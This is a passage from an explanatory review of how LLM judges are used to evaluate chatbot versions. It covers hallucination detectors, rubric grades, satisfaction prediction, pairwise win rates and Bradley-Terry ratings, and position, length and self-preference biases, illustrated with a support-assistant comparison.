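
Strong judges also disagree about how much hallucination there is. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five judges grade the same answers from two small models that coach dental hygiene students. The judges flagged between 3.5% and 21.5% of the first model's answers as hallucinated, and between 4.5% and 39% of the second's. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest figure for both models, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 15.5% and 19%. All five flagged the first model less often, but the difference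 was 1 point under one judge and 17.5 points under another. The judges had no reference answer for this criterion, and no expert has labelled the responses, so nobody knows which judge came closest to the true rate.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of judge tend to make the same mistakes, and agree with one another more than with human labels. Adding judges until they agree therefore would not show that the detector is accurate.

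### Unequal errors between real versions

The case closest to the support example is JAMN Bot, an assistant that answers students' questions about deferring exams. The deployed assistant ran on a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues wrote 43 questions for it in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026). Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored the answers from 0 to 2 on groundedness (whether the documents support the answer) and correctness. Agreement between the judge and the people, corrected for chance, was 0.400 on groundedness and 0.144 on correctness, where 1 is perfect.

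The assistant's small size does not explain this result, because the judge was a large model and could read the passages the assistant had retrieved. One likely reason for the gap between the two figures is that those passages are enough to check groundedness but not always correctness. For 4 of the 36 questions that the documents could answer, the search did not retrieve the passage containing the answer.

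Farinas and colleagues then tested a second version, which ran the same model uncompressed through a hosting service. On correctness, the judge's agreement with people rose to 0.463. The average human score rose from 1.24 to 1.43, but the judge's average rose only from 1.44 to about 1.48. The judge had overrated the weaker version, so its scores showed only about a fifth of the improvement that people saw. Its scores did move in the right direction, and 43 questions is a small sample, but a team relying on the judge could easily have decided that the better version wasn't worth the cost.

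Changing a prompt's wording may shift a detector's errors. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) used six kinds of prompt to ask six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and had an automatic scorer flag unsupported claims. The scorer looked accurate overall, with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right) of 0.916 out of 1. But it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 clean answers under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another. These counts are too small to rule out chance. A comparison of two prompts on 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence, with a difference of 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference labels. Two other comparisons kept their direction under the reference labels. Those labels came from another language model, so the study shows that how much automated graders disagree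 can vary with the prompt, but it doesn't show which grader people would agree with.

Changing the model being judged can have a larger effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how accurately two judges graded answers to exam-style questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the better judge's (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was similar for both models, at 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. When accuracy differed this much, reusing one model's correction for the other could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was sometimes worse than none.

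Ameur and colleagues found the same danger in a partly simulated comparison of four AI agents. Applying a single correction to all four never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts. They also cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs probably involve harder tasks, but the judges would still miss quite different shares of successes for two agents whose runs differ in length.

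### Which answers to label

Labelling a random sample of B's answers is inefficient because hallucinations are rare. If B's true rate is 4.6%, a sample of 200 contains about nine hallucinated answers. If the detector catches six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.35 to 0.88, and the lower end is just above the point where B loses its lead. Crayton had the same problem. With 48 labels per prompt, the corrected difference between two prompts was 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited test questions, one fairly accurate judge would need about 200 labelled answers to narrow the interval for a single version's rate to less than 10 points.

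Labelling answers that the detector passed is a quicker way to find out whether it is missing B's errors. Suppose reviewers read a random 200 of the 920 answers from B that it passed. They would expect to find about 3 hallucinations if its sensitivity on B is 0.70, and about 18 if it is 0.30. Reviewers should also read the 80 flagged answers, to catch a difference in false alarms. About 32 of the flags would be correct if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and about 75 if it is 0.5%. The team should do the same for A. It can then combine the labels with the detector's verdicts to estimate each version's hallucination rate.

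The human labels can also be wrong. The three people who scored the deployed JAMN Bot were unanimous on 90% of answers for groundedness but only 56% for correctness. If the support team's reviewers disagree that often, some of the detector's apparent errors will be the reviewers' mistakes, so at least two reviewers should label the same portion of the answers. They should not see the detector's verdict or which version wrote the answer, since either could bias their labels towards the result the team is trying to check.

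## Checking a content-quality score against the people who asked

Even if the detector passes its checks and B does make fewer false statements than A, the team still has to interpret the judge's grades, 4.1 for A and 4.3 for B. These grades cover more than accuracy, so they seem closer to satisfaction than a hallucination rate does. But they are based only on the conversation, without the customer's knowledge of what it was for.

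### How a judge arrives at a grade

To get grades, a team sends the judge a prompt containing the customer's request, the assistant's answer and a *rubric*, a list of written criteria with a description of each grade. The rubric might reserve a 5 for answers that resolve the request completely and clearly, and a 3 for answers that leave out something important. The judge usually writes its reasoning and then a grade. Alternatively, a program can average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives a 10% chance to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.3.

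An overall grade combines several qualities, so different faults can produce the same number. Suppose a customer asks how to change the delivery address on an existing order. One answer describes the right procedure but omits the final step, so the change doesn't take effect. Another gives complete instructions for changing the address on future orders. On fluency, relevance and completeness, the first answer might get 5, 5 and 2, and the second 5, 2 and 5. Both average 4, although neither gets the existing order sent to the new address. Including fluency also makes the average less sensitive to the other two criteria, because nearly every answer from a current model reads well and gets a 5 for it. A three-point drop in relevance then lowers the average by only one point.

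Scoring each criterion separately helps only if the scores measure different things. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of human raters by Xiao and colleagues, which found that one person's scores for coherence and relevance could agree as closely as different people's scores for the same criterion. Someone who likes an answer may give it higher scores on every criterion.

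*The Real, the Better* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes two scales that Baidu, the Chinese search company, used to rate the answers in its search results. On the quality scale, "Medium" covers both redundant text and text that doesn't solve the main need. The satisfaction scale separates these faults to some extent, because an answer that meets the main need but is too long or badly laid out counts as partially satisfying. When the researchers trained a model to write answers that a classifier predicted would earn clicks and likes, the share rated good or excellent on the quality scale rose, but the satisfaction results fell below those of the model they had started with. Annotators gave both sets of ratings, so the people who typed the searches might have disagreed with both.

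### Predicting satisfaction from success and effort

Researchers tried to predict users' ratings from measurable features of a conversation before large language models existed. In 1997, *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues) proposed a method for evaluating systems that people talk to. It compares two train-timetable services. One asks the caller to confirm every detail and takes 23 utterances to give a departure time. The other confirms details as it goes along and takes 10, but it makes more mistakes that nobody corrects. Earlier evaluation methods could measure both differences but couldn't determine which mattered more to callers.

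PARADISE uses callers' ratings to settle this. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, state its formula as

performance = α × N(κ) − [*w*₁ × N(*c*₁) + *w*₂ × N(*c*₂) + …]

Here κ (kappa) measures task success as the share of details, such as the departure city, that ended up correct, adjusted for chance. In the invented data Walker and colleagues use, the cautious service gets 79.5% of details right and the brisk one 59%, while chance alone would give 7.9%. The cautious service's κ is (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079), or 0.78, and the brisk one's is 0.55. Each *c* measures something the service should keep low, such as the number of utterances or corrections. N puts all the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its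 values spread.

Callers rate their conversations, and a linear regression finds the weights α, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that best reproduce the ratings. Suppose the cautious service is one standard deviation above average on both success and length, and the brisk service is one standard deviation below average on both. With a weight of 0.5 on success and 0.3 on length, which is subtracted, the cautious service scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the brisk service scores −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. If the two weights were swapped, the brisk service would score higher.

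This approach works only if the weights also hold for new systems and users. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when researchers fitted the formula to one system and tested it on others, it predicted ratings much better for one of them than for another. It also couldn't distinguish between groups of users. A support team that fitted such a formula to A's conversations would have to check that it also worked for B's.

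Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues applied the method to a modern coding assistant. Programmers used the assistant to check whether medical-records software met privacy rules, then rated their satisfaction. The researchers started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction for 32 conversations and removed the weakest one at a time until three were left. Satisfaction tended to be lower when responses were longer and higher when the assistant took the initiative. It also tended to be lower when more turns supplied information, but that count rose and fell almost exactly with the total number of turns, so people may simply have disliked long conversations.

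Task success was the last predictor to drop out. That is weak evidence that success doesn't matter, because 32 conversations are very few for choosing among 21 predictors. The result on wordiness is easier to believe because wordiness was also among the main reasons for negative feedback in UXBench.

### Nine questions instead of one

Hashemi and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, could predict the ratings people gave to conversations they had held themselves. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so its accuracy is now mostly of historical interest, but the design of the test is still useful.

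The researchers wrote nine questions about conversations in which an assistant gives technical help with Microsoft's cloud service. Eight cover aspects such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and efficiency, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. The judge answers each question in a separate request by giving a probability for every possible answer. A small neural network then uses these probabilities to predict a particular person's rating. Raters share part of the network, but the rest is specific to each of them because some people give top marks much more often than others.

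Ratings by 24 professional annotators of 250 conversations between assistants and simulated users were used to train the network. For the main test, 13 of these annotators talked to the assistants themselves and rated the resulting 223 conversations. Having taken part, they were in a good position to judge how each conversation had gone, although they worked on set topics and didn't have a real fault to fix.

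The table gives each method's *root-mean-square error*, which is the square root of the average squared error and so counts large misses more heavily.

| Prediction of the user's overall rating | Error, on a scale of 1 to 4 | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess every time | 0.82 | None |
| The judge's most likely satisfaction grade | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| The average over the judge's possible grades | 0.90 | 0.14 |
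| The satisfaction grade, calibrated to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| FActScore | Not given | 0.22 |
| All nine answers, calibrated to each rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| As above, with the rater's own answers to the eight specific questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

When the researchers asked the judge directly how satisfied the user would be, its grades were further from users' actual satisfaction than a constant guess. That alone doesn't make the grades uninformative, since a judge that ranked every conversation perfectly but graded each one a point too high could also lose to a constant guess. But the grades also correlated only weakly with satisfaction. FActScore, the share of supported facts, did no better than the calibrated satisfaction grade, so a low hallucination rate would have been little help in identifying which conversations had pleased users.

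Combining all nine answers roughly halved the error of the constant guess, but such a low error is hard to reconcile with the modest correlation. In the simulated conversations, the paper reports an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40, and the constant guess again has an error of 0.82. If the correlation across all those ratings were 0.40, the error would be at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or about 0.75. Both figures can be right only if they describe different things, for instance if the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each rater. Most of the improvement would then come from learning how generous each rater is, which doesn't help to identify the conversations that went badly. In the live test, the error rose from 0.42 to 0.60 without the part of the network specific to each rater, which is consistent with this explanation.

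The last row of the table shows that the questions were reasonable, because the network predicted users' overall satisfaction well when it had their own answers to the eight specific questions. GPT-3.5 had trouble answering those questions as the users did. It did worst on redundancy, conciseness and efficiency, where its answers correlated with theirs at only 0.03 to 0.06. A current judge would probably do better, but whether an answer wasted someone's time still depends partly on what that person already knew.

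Calibrating to each rater also requires earlier ratings from the same person. A support team will have few of these, since most customers never rate a conversation and many contact support only once.

### Strong scores, then 21 interviews

In a more recent study, *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) started with a system that already had good automated scores. Their system, MyScholarQA, writes research reports for scientists. It infers a user's profile from papers they select, suggests ways to tailor a report to that profile, and writes the report using the suggestions the user accepts.

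The researchers first tested the system on simulated users, based on computer scientists' published papers, and had a language model grade the results. The model judged that 97% of the statements in the profiles agreed with the papers they cited. It chose the tailored set of suggestions over a generic one more than 90% of the time. The system's reports scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures, including coverage and citation accuracy.

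Balepur and colleagues then watched 21 researchers use the tool on their own questions in 90-minute interviews. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 items they judged, so the good scores were not meaningless. The team identified nine common flaws in the rest. Some profiles used terms from the wrong field, overgeneralised from a few papers, presented routine conventions as personal traits, or drew false contrasts. Some suggestions were too narrow or off topic. Some reports were vague, had an unsuitable format, or ignored part of an instruction.

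Two of these flaws concern what the user was trying to do. Suppose a scientist who has published on machine translation asks for an overview of how to evaluate chatbots, and the tool suggests adding a section on translation metrics. The suggestion fits the scientist's profile very well, and a judge rating personalization would approve of it, but it distracts from the overview the scientist wants. About 24% of the suggestions that participants disliked were off topic in this way.

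Now suppose the tool suggests covering only chatbots that interview patients. The suggestion is on topic, and an answer that followed it could be accurate and well cited, but the answer would leave out most of what an overview needs. The most common complaint about suggestions was that they were too narrow, which applied to about 44% of the suggestions participants disliked. A judge can detect this problem only if it is given the scope the person had in mind.

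Balepur and colleagues write that their automated measures missed all nine flaws. This is slightly too strong for off-topic suggestions, because tailored suggestions did worse than generic ones on an automated test of whether they conflicted with the question. Across four models, 72% to 84% of the tailored suggestions passed, compared with 89% to 94% of the generic ones. This warning was easy to overlook among 16 measures, most of which looked good.

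The researchers then tested whether judges could find the flaws if told what to look for. They matched each disliked item with two that the same user had liked, one chosen for its similar style. Four judges received the material the user had seen, a definition of the flaw and six worked examples, and had to predict whether the user would like the item. Always guessing "liked" would be right about 67% of the time, since two-thirds of the items were liked, and none of the judges did significantly better.

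This is a poor result, but the judges' verdicts may still be informative. A judge that caught 60% of the disliked items and passed 70% of the liked ones would be informative, and it would also be right 67% of the time. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt, or a model trained on more user feedback, might do better. Even so, a judge would miss some objections. Participants rejected certain suggestions because they doubted that the tool could carry them out, and a judge can't detect that from the text of a suggestion.

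### One request, two intents

An *intent* is what a person wants to achieve with a request, and the same words can express different intents. Suppose two customers ask the support assistant, "How do I cancel my subscription?" One no longer uses the product and wants to leave. The other will be abroad for three months and wants to stop paying while away. The company offers a pause that keeps saved files, whereas cancelling deletes them. The assistant gives both customers correct steps for cancelling and warns them that it will delete their files.

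The customer who is leaving rates the answer 5, and the traveller, who never learns about the pause, rates it 2. The judge sees the same text both times, so it gives the same grade, apart from small variations between runs. A grade of 5 would be right for the customer who is leaving but three points too high for the traveller, and a grade of 3.5 would be off by 1.5 points for both. A more capable judge couldn't fix this from the request and answer alone, because the missing information is about the customer. The account history might help if it showed, for example, that the traveller had used the product every day until now.

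In *MapSatisfyBench*, Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in a map app. A user searches for a hospital near a railway station and then asks, "How can I get there?" Driving directions would be a valid answer but no use to someone who has just arrived by train and has no car. The researchers assembled 500 cases from a map service's anonymised records. They used what people did after each request to identify unstated needs, and kept only the needs that an assistant could have inferred beforehand.

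In the main test of 12 models, the best score for meeting stated requirements was 0.93 out of 1, but the best for unstated needs was 0.72. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest faithfulness score, 0.96, but scored only 0.54 on unstated needs. A language model did the grading, and the researchers inferred the needs from behaviour without asking anyone for a rating. The results show that faithful answers can miss what a request implies, but they don't measure how users felt about the answers.

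An assistant can often resolve the ambiguity by asking the customer, "Do you want to leave, or just stop paying for a while?" A judge that sees only this turn may grade it low because it doesn't yet solve anything. In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their own test has this weakness, since it covers single answers.

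Average ratings from real customers can also hide the problem. Suppose A asks the question and B goes straight to the cancellation steps. Out of 100 customers, 70 want to leave and 30 want to pause. Everyone gets the right help from A but rates it 4 because of the extra step. B gets a 5 from the 70 and a 2 from the 30. Its average of 4.1 is higher than A's, even though B failed 30 people and A failed none. The team will see the difference if it reports the share of low ratings beside the average.

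### When averages agree and individual predictions fail

Despite that weakness, Wang, Mo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between a judge's benchmark scores and users' reported satisfaction. They collected 1,846 real requests from 712 people in 23 countries, who labelled each request with one of six intents: finding facts, solving professional problems, working on text, getting advice, seeking creative ideas and leisure. GPT-4 then graded ten AI services' answers to 1,024 of these requests. Its prompt included the intent, five criteria suited to that intent, and a reference answer that counted as an 8 out of 10.

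That correlation compares six pairs of averages, one for each intent. The benchmark scores, averaged over the ten services, ranged from about 6.5 for leisure to 7.5 for working on text. The satisfaction figures came from 420 participants who gave general ratings of how well AI services had met their needs for each intent. They didn't rate the answers that GPT-4 graded. The judge and the users broadly agreed on which kinds of request the services handled well, but with only six points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.6 to 0.99. The support team also can't tell from this correlation whether a judge can choose between two versions that answer the same kinds of request.

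Correlations are much lower for single conversations from the same collection. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several judging methods with users' ratings of 584 individual conversations and found correlations from 0.16 to 0.28. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, which may explain part of the gap. But averaging could produce a gap this large even with the same judge.

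Suppose average satisfaction varies between intents with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, while people with the same intent differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1 point. Imagine a judge that knows the average for each intent and nothing else. It gives every leisure request the same grade, every factual question another grade, and so on. Its averages match the users' averages perfectly. Its correlation with individual ratings is

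√[0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 1²)] ≈ 0.24

because nearly all the variation in ratings is between people with the same intent, and this judge can't detect any of it.

The support team could use such a judge to learn that billing questions go worse than password questions, but not to identify yesterday's unhappy customers. Any judge can also skew a comparison of A with B if its mistakes depend on the version. This could happen in the cancellation example if the judge marks A down every time it asks a useful question.

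### Predicting one person's reaction to one answer

If the missing information is about the user, giving it to the judge should help. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested this with Chinese speakers who used an assistant to plan meals, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill. After each conversation, participants rated each of the assistant's turns from 1 to 5. The main test covered 6,474 turns from 90 people.

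When judges were given only the task and the conversation, their scores correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. The researchers then gave the judge a profile of each user and a summary of that user's past ratings. A language model wrote the summary by comparing answers the person had rated 3 with those rated 4, to find what made an answer acceptable, and then comparing 4s with 5s. All the past ratings came from other kinds of task, so the summary used to judge a travel plan might cover only the person's ratings of recipes and gifts. Finally, the researchers adjusted the predicted scores to match how often the person had given each rating before. The correlation rose to 0.36.

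Much of this gain seems to come from knowing how strictly each person rates. A method that reused the rating of the most similar earlier turn, without judging the new answer, reached 0.33. Judging the answer helped more with finding dissatisfied users, where the judge with the summary had an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.24 for reused ratings and at most 0.30 for judges without personal information. On a subset of 20 users, the newer GPT-5.4 mini reached a correlation of 0.42 with the same kind of summary, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3-8B.

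Personal history can mislead a judge too. In one case, a user was dissatisfied with an answer about an anniversary gift. The judge also gave it a low score, but its explanation cited travel and language-learning requirements from the user's other conversations. A support judge with access to account history could make the same kind of mistake, for example by assuming that a customer who once asked for a refund wants another one.

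Wang, Guo and colleagues then used their judge to compare seven models. Each model wrote a new reply at 300 points in the recorded conversations, and the judge predicted how the original user would have rated it. No user saw the new replies. Kimi K2.6 came first with an average of 4.81, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.64. The published confidence intervals account for the limited number of users but not for the judge's errors. The researchers describe the benchmark as a way to screen models before a study with real users. The gap between those two models is about as large as B's lead over A, and the support team's judge had no information about its customers.

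## Reading a pairwise win rate

The support team's judge compared both versions' answers to the same requests and chose B's 56% of the time. Choosing between two answers is easier than grading one, because the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 4 from a 5. But a win rate discards some information that an average grade keeps.

### From votes to ratings

The judge picks an answer for each request or, if its instructions allow, declares a tie. Teams often count a tie as half a win for each version. B's 56% could therefore come from 560 wins and 440 losses, or from 400 wins, 280 losses and 320 ties. In the second case, B won 59% of the comparisons that had a winner, so the team should report the number of ties and how it counted them.

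A win rate also depends on the opponent. To rank many systems that have not all met, researchers use the *Bradley-Terry model*. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. The model gives each system a strength, π, chosen to fit the recorded votes as well as possible:

P(B beats A) = π_B ÷ (π_B + π_A)

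The ratio π_B ÷ π_A is the odds that B wins. Leaderboards usually convert odds to a scale on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀[win rate ÷ (1 − win rate)]

B's odds of winning are 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27, so its lead is about 42 points. The confidence interval of 53% to 59% corresponds to a lead of roughly 21 to 63 points.

With only two versions, the rating is the win rate in other units, but it becomes useful when there is a third. If A beats an older version C 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5. The model multiplies these by B's odds of 1.27 against A to predict that B would beat C 66% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe each system, which is false if B usually beats A, A usually beats C and C usually beats B. That can happen when the three are good at different kinds of request.

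### What comparisons do well

Readers can compare two answers without agreeing on a grading scale. If a strict reader would give A's answer a 2 and B's a 3, and a generous reader would give them a 4 and a 5, both vote for B. Comparisons can also reveal differences too small to change a grade, such as a courier's phone number that only one of two good answers includes. The team also needs relatively few comparisons. If B's true win rate is 56%, about 540 comparisons give the team an 80% chance of showing that it is above 50%.

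Judges also tend to agree with people more when comparing answers than when grading them individually. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) evaluated 30 models in ten Indian languages, using GPT-4 as the judge and three native speakers for each item. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for single answers. Agreement among the annotators fell less, from 0.54 to 0.49, so most of the drop was specific to the judge. Most annotators also found comparing easier.

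In comparisons, the judge agreed with people less on questions about local culture (0.44) than on health and finance (0.55). It also agreed with people less in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a support team with customers in several languages should still check its judge in each language.

Comparisons may also hold up better over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". The models themselves had not changed, yet for the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared among returning voters, so newcomers alone can't explain it. Voters became harder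 to please, but their preferences between models held steady in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

A company whose satisfaction ratings fell this way might blame its latest update. Running the old and new versions side by side would help show whether the update caused the drop.

### Winning more often while satisfying less

A comparison doesn't record the voter's standard, so it can't show whether anyone is satisfied. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes across the site went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so visitors were no less likely to reject both answers even though they clearly preferred the newer models.

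A win rate also ignores how much better the winning answer is. Suppose B's wording is slightly clearer on 56 of every 100 requests, and customers would rate those answers 0.2 points higher. On the other 44, B leaves out a step, and customers would rate its answers 0.5 points lower. The change in average satisfaction is

0.56 × 0.2 − 0.44 × 0.5 = −0.108

B wins 56% of the time, but satisfaction falls by about 0.11 points. For satisfaction to rise, each of B's losses would have to lower it by less than about 0.25 points. The team could have the judge label each preference as slight, clear or decisive, but this helps only if the faults the judge rates as serious are the ones customers consider serious.

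A winning answer may not be good enough either. If customers would reject both answers to 300 of the 1,000 requests and the team counts those as ties, B still has a 56% win rate with 410 wins and 290 losses. Without a way to reject both answers, the judge may pick one anyway. In PARIKSHA, when annotators marked both answers as hallucinated, GPT-4 chose a winner in 87% of comparisons, while people did so in 53%. Watts and colleagues suggest that confidently worded hallucinations misled GPT-4. The team should offer "both are bad" as a separate option and report how often the judge chooses it.

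### The order of the answers

A language model judging two answers may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by generating pairs of similar answers and showing each pair to the models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, and Claude v1 for only 24%. On more varied answers, with a correction for order, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

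A judge might pick whichever answer comes first on 40% of requests and prefer B on 60% of the rest. B's win rate is then 76% if it always comes first and 36% if it always comes second. Randomising the order gives 56%. This removes any advantage or disadvantage B gets from its position, but it pulls the result towards 50% because the judge's choice on 40% of requests is now random.

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter correction. They ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. With the imaginary judge, B would win 36% of comparisons, A would win 24%, and 40% would be ties. B's win rate is still 56% if ties count as half a win, but the team can now see that B wins 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties.

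Newer judges still have this problem. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of news articles. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could switch their preference from the first summary to the second.

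Allowing ties did not reliably help on its own. It worked better when the judges also wrote an analysis of each criterion before choosing. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging each criterion without either change. But the judges called a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons, and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues did not test whether the more consistent verdicts were closer to people's.

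The size of the bias also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer. The support team should therefore test its own judge for this bias on answers from A and B. Two versions of one product often give similar answers, and order is most likely to matter when the answers are similar.

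### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether model judges prefer answers padded with repeated information. They took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 resisted repeated lists, but it did not ignore length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. One model's win rate was 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible.

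Their correction, *length control*, fits a logistic regression, which here predicts the logarithm of the odds of winning:

log odds = difference between the models + effect of length + effect of the instruction's difficulty

Setting the length term to zero then estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. This narrowed the same model's range to 41.9%–51.6% and raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction was incomplete, since Claude 2.1 still scored 18% with concise answers and 30% with detailed ones.

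If B's answers are longer than A's, controlling for length could change the result. Suppose the extra length multiplies B's odds of winning by 1.35 in the regression. Dividing 1.27 by 1.35 gives odds of 0.94, or a win rate of about 49%, so B no longer leads.

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the lengths vary enough. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate may be wrong if a model never produces both long and short answers. If every answer from B is twice as long as A's, the regression can't separate B's quality from its length. The team could instead make the answers similar in length. Zarei and colleagues had models revise their summaries until they were close to a target length. Excluding ties, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons before the revision and 57% afterwards. After the revision, the winning summary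 was only about one word longer on average than the losing one.

*Style control* applies the same kind of regression to formatting. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research organisation then running Chatbot Arena, reports that adjusting for length, headings, lists and bold text changed the site's ranking. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Chatbot Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

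*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The live leaderboard's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The researchers then checked whether the adjusted rankings agreed better with tests of capability, such as science questions and programming tasks. Adjusting for formatting alone gave slightly lower correlations on all seven tests, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance. These results give no evidence that the adjustment helps identify more capable models, and the tests don't measure user satisfaction.

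Numbered steps can make it easier to reset a password, and a longer answer may contain the detail a customer needs. Controlling for length and style estimates which version would win if the answers were similar in both, but customers will receive B's answers as B writes them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings. If the two win rates differ widely, the support team would have reason to ask customers whether they like the longer or more heavily formatted answers.

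### Judges and their own answers

If version B runs on the same model as the judge, the judge may favour it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. They had too little data to establish whether this was *self-preference*, a bias towards a judge's own output. A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

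In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation, which is that a judge that gets a hard question wrong may also be bad at choosing between answers to it. In cases where the judge's own answer was worse than its opponent's, they replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge was only bad at choosing, it should have picked the replacement about as often as its own answer.

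About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance when retested. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 38% chance of being better, but that was only 5 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 44% chance, 23 points more than it gave other models', so some bias remained.

Studies of newer judges disagree about how common self-preference is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that some judges scored their own output higher and others scored it lower, and that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the written grading criteria did not weaken the effect, and the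 results suggest that hiding the models' names does little to prevent it.

The team can avoid relying on either result by using a judge from a company that supplies neither version's model. Self-preference matters less if A and B run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, because any bias should affect both similarly.

### Judges, arena visitors and customers

Voters in public arenas wrote the requests themselves and know what they wanted, so their votes are closer to user satisfaction than a judge's are. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 visitors' votes with experts' choices. Excluding ties, they agreed 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

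You can know what you want and still be unable to tell whether an answer is reliable. Search Arena collected more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web and cite sources, and answers with more citations tended to win. It used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations and added the results to a Bradley-Terry model. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, so both were associated with similarly higher odds of winning. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may differ in other ways, but it suggests that voters seldom checked the links. If B adds a help-page link to every sentence, its win rate could rise even if half of the links are irrelevant.

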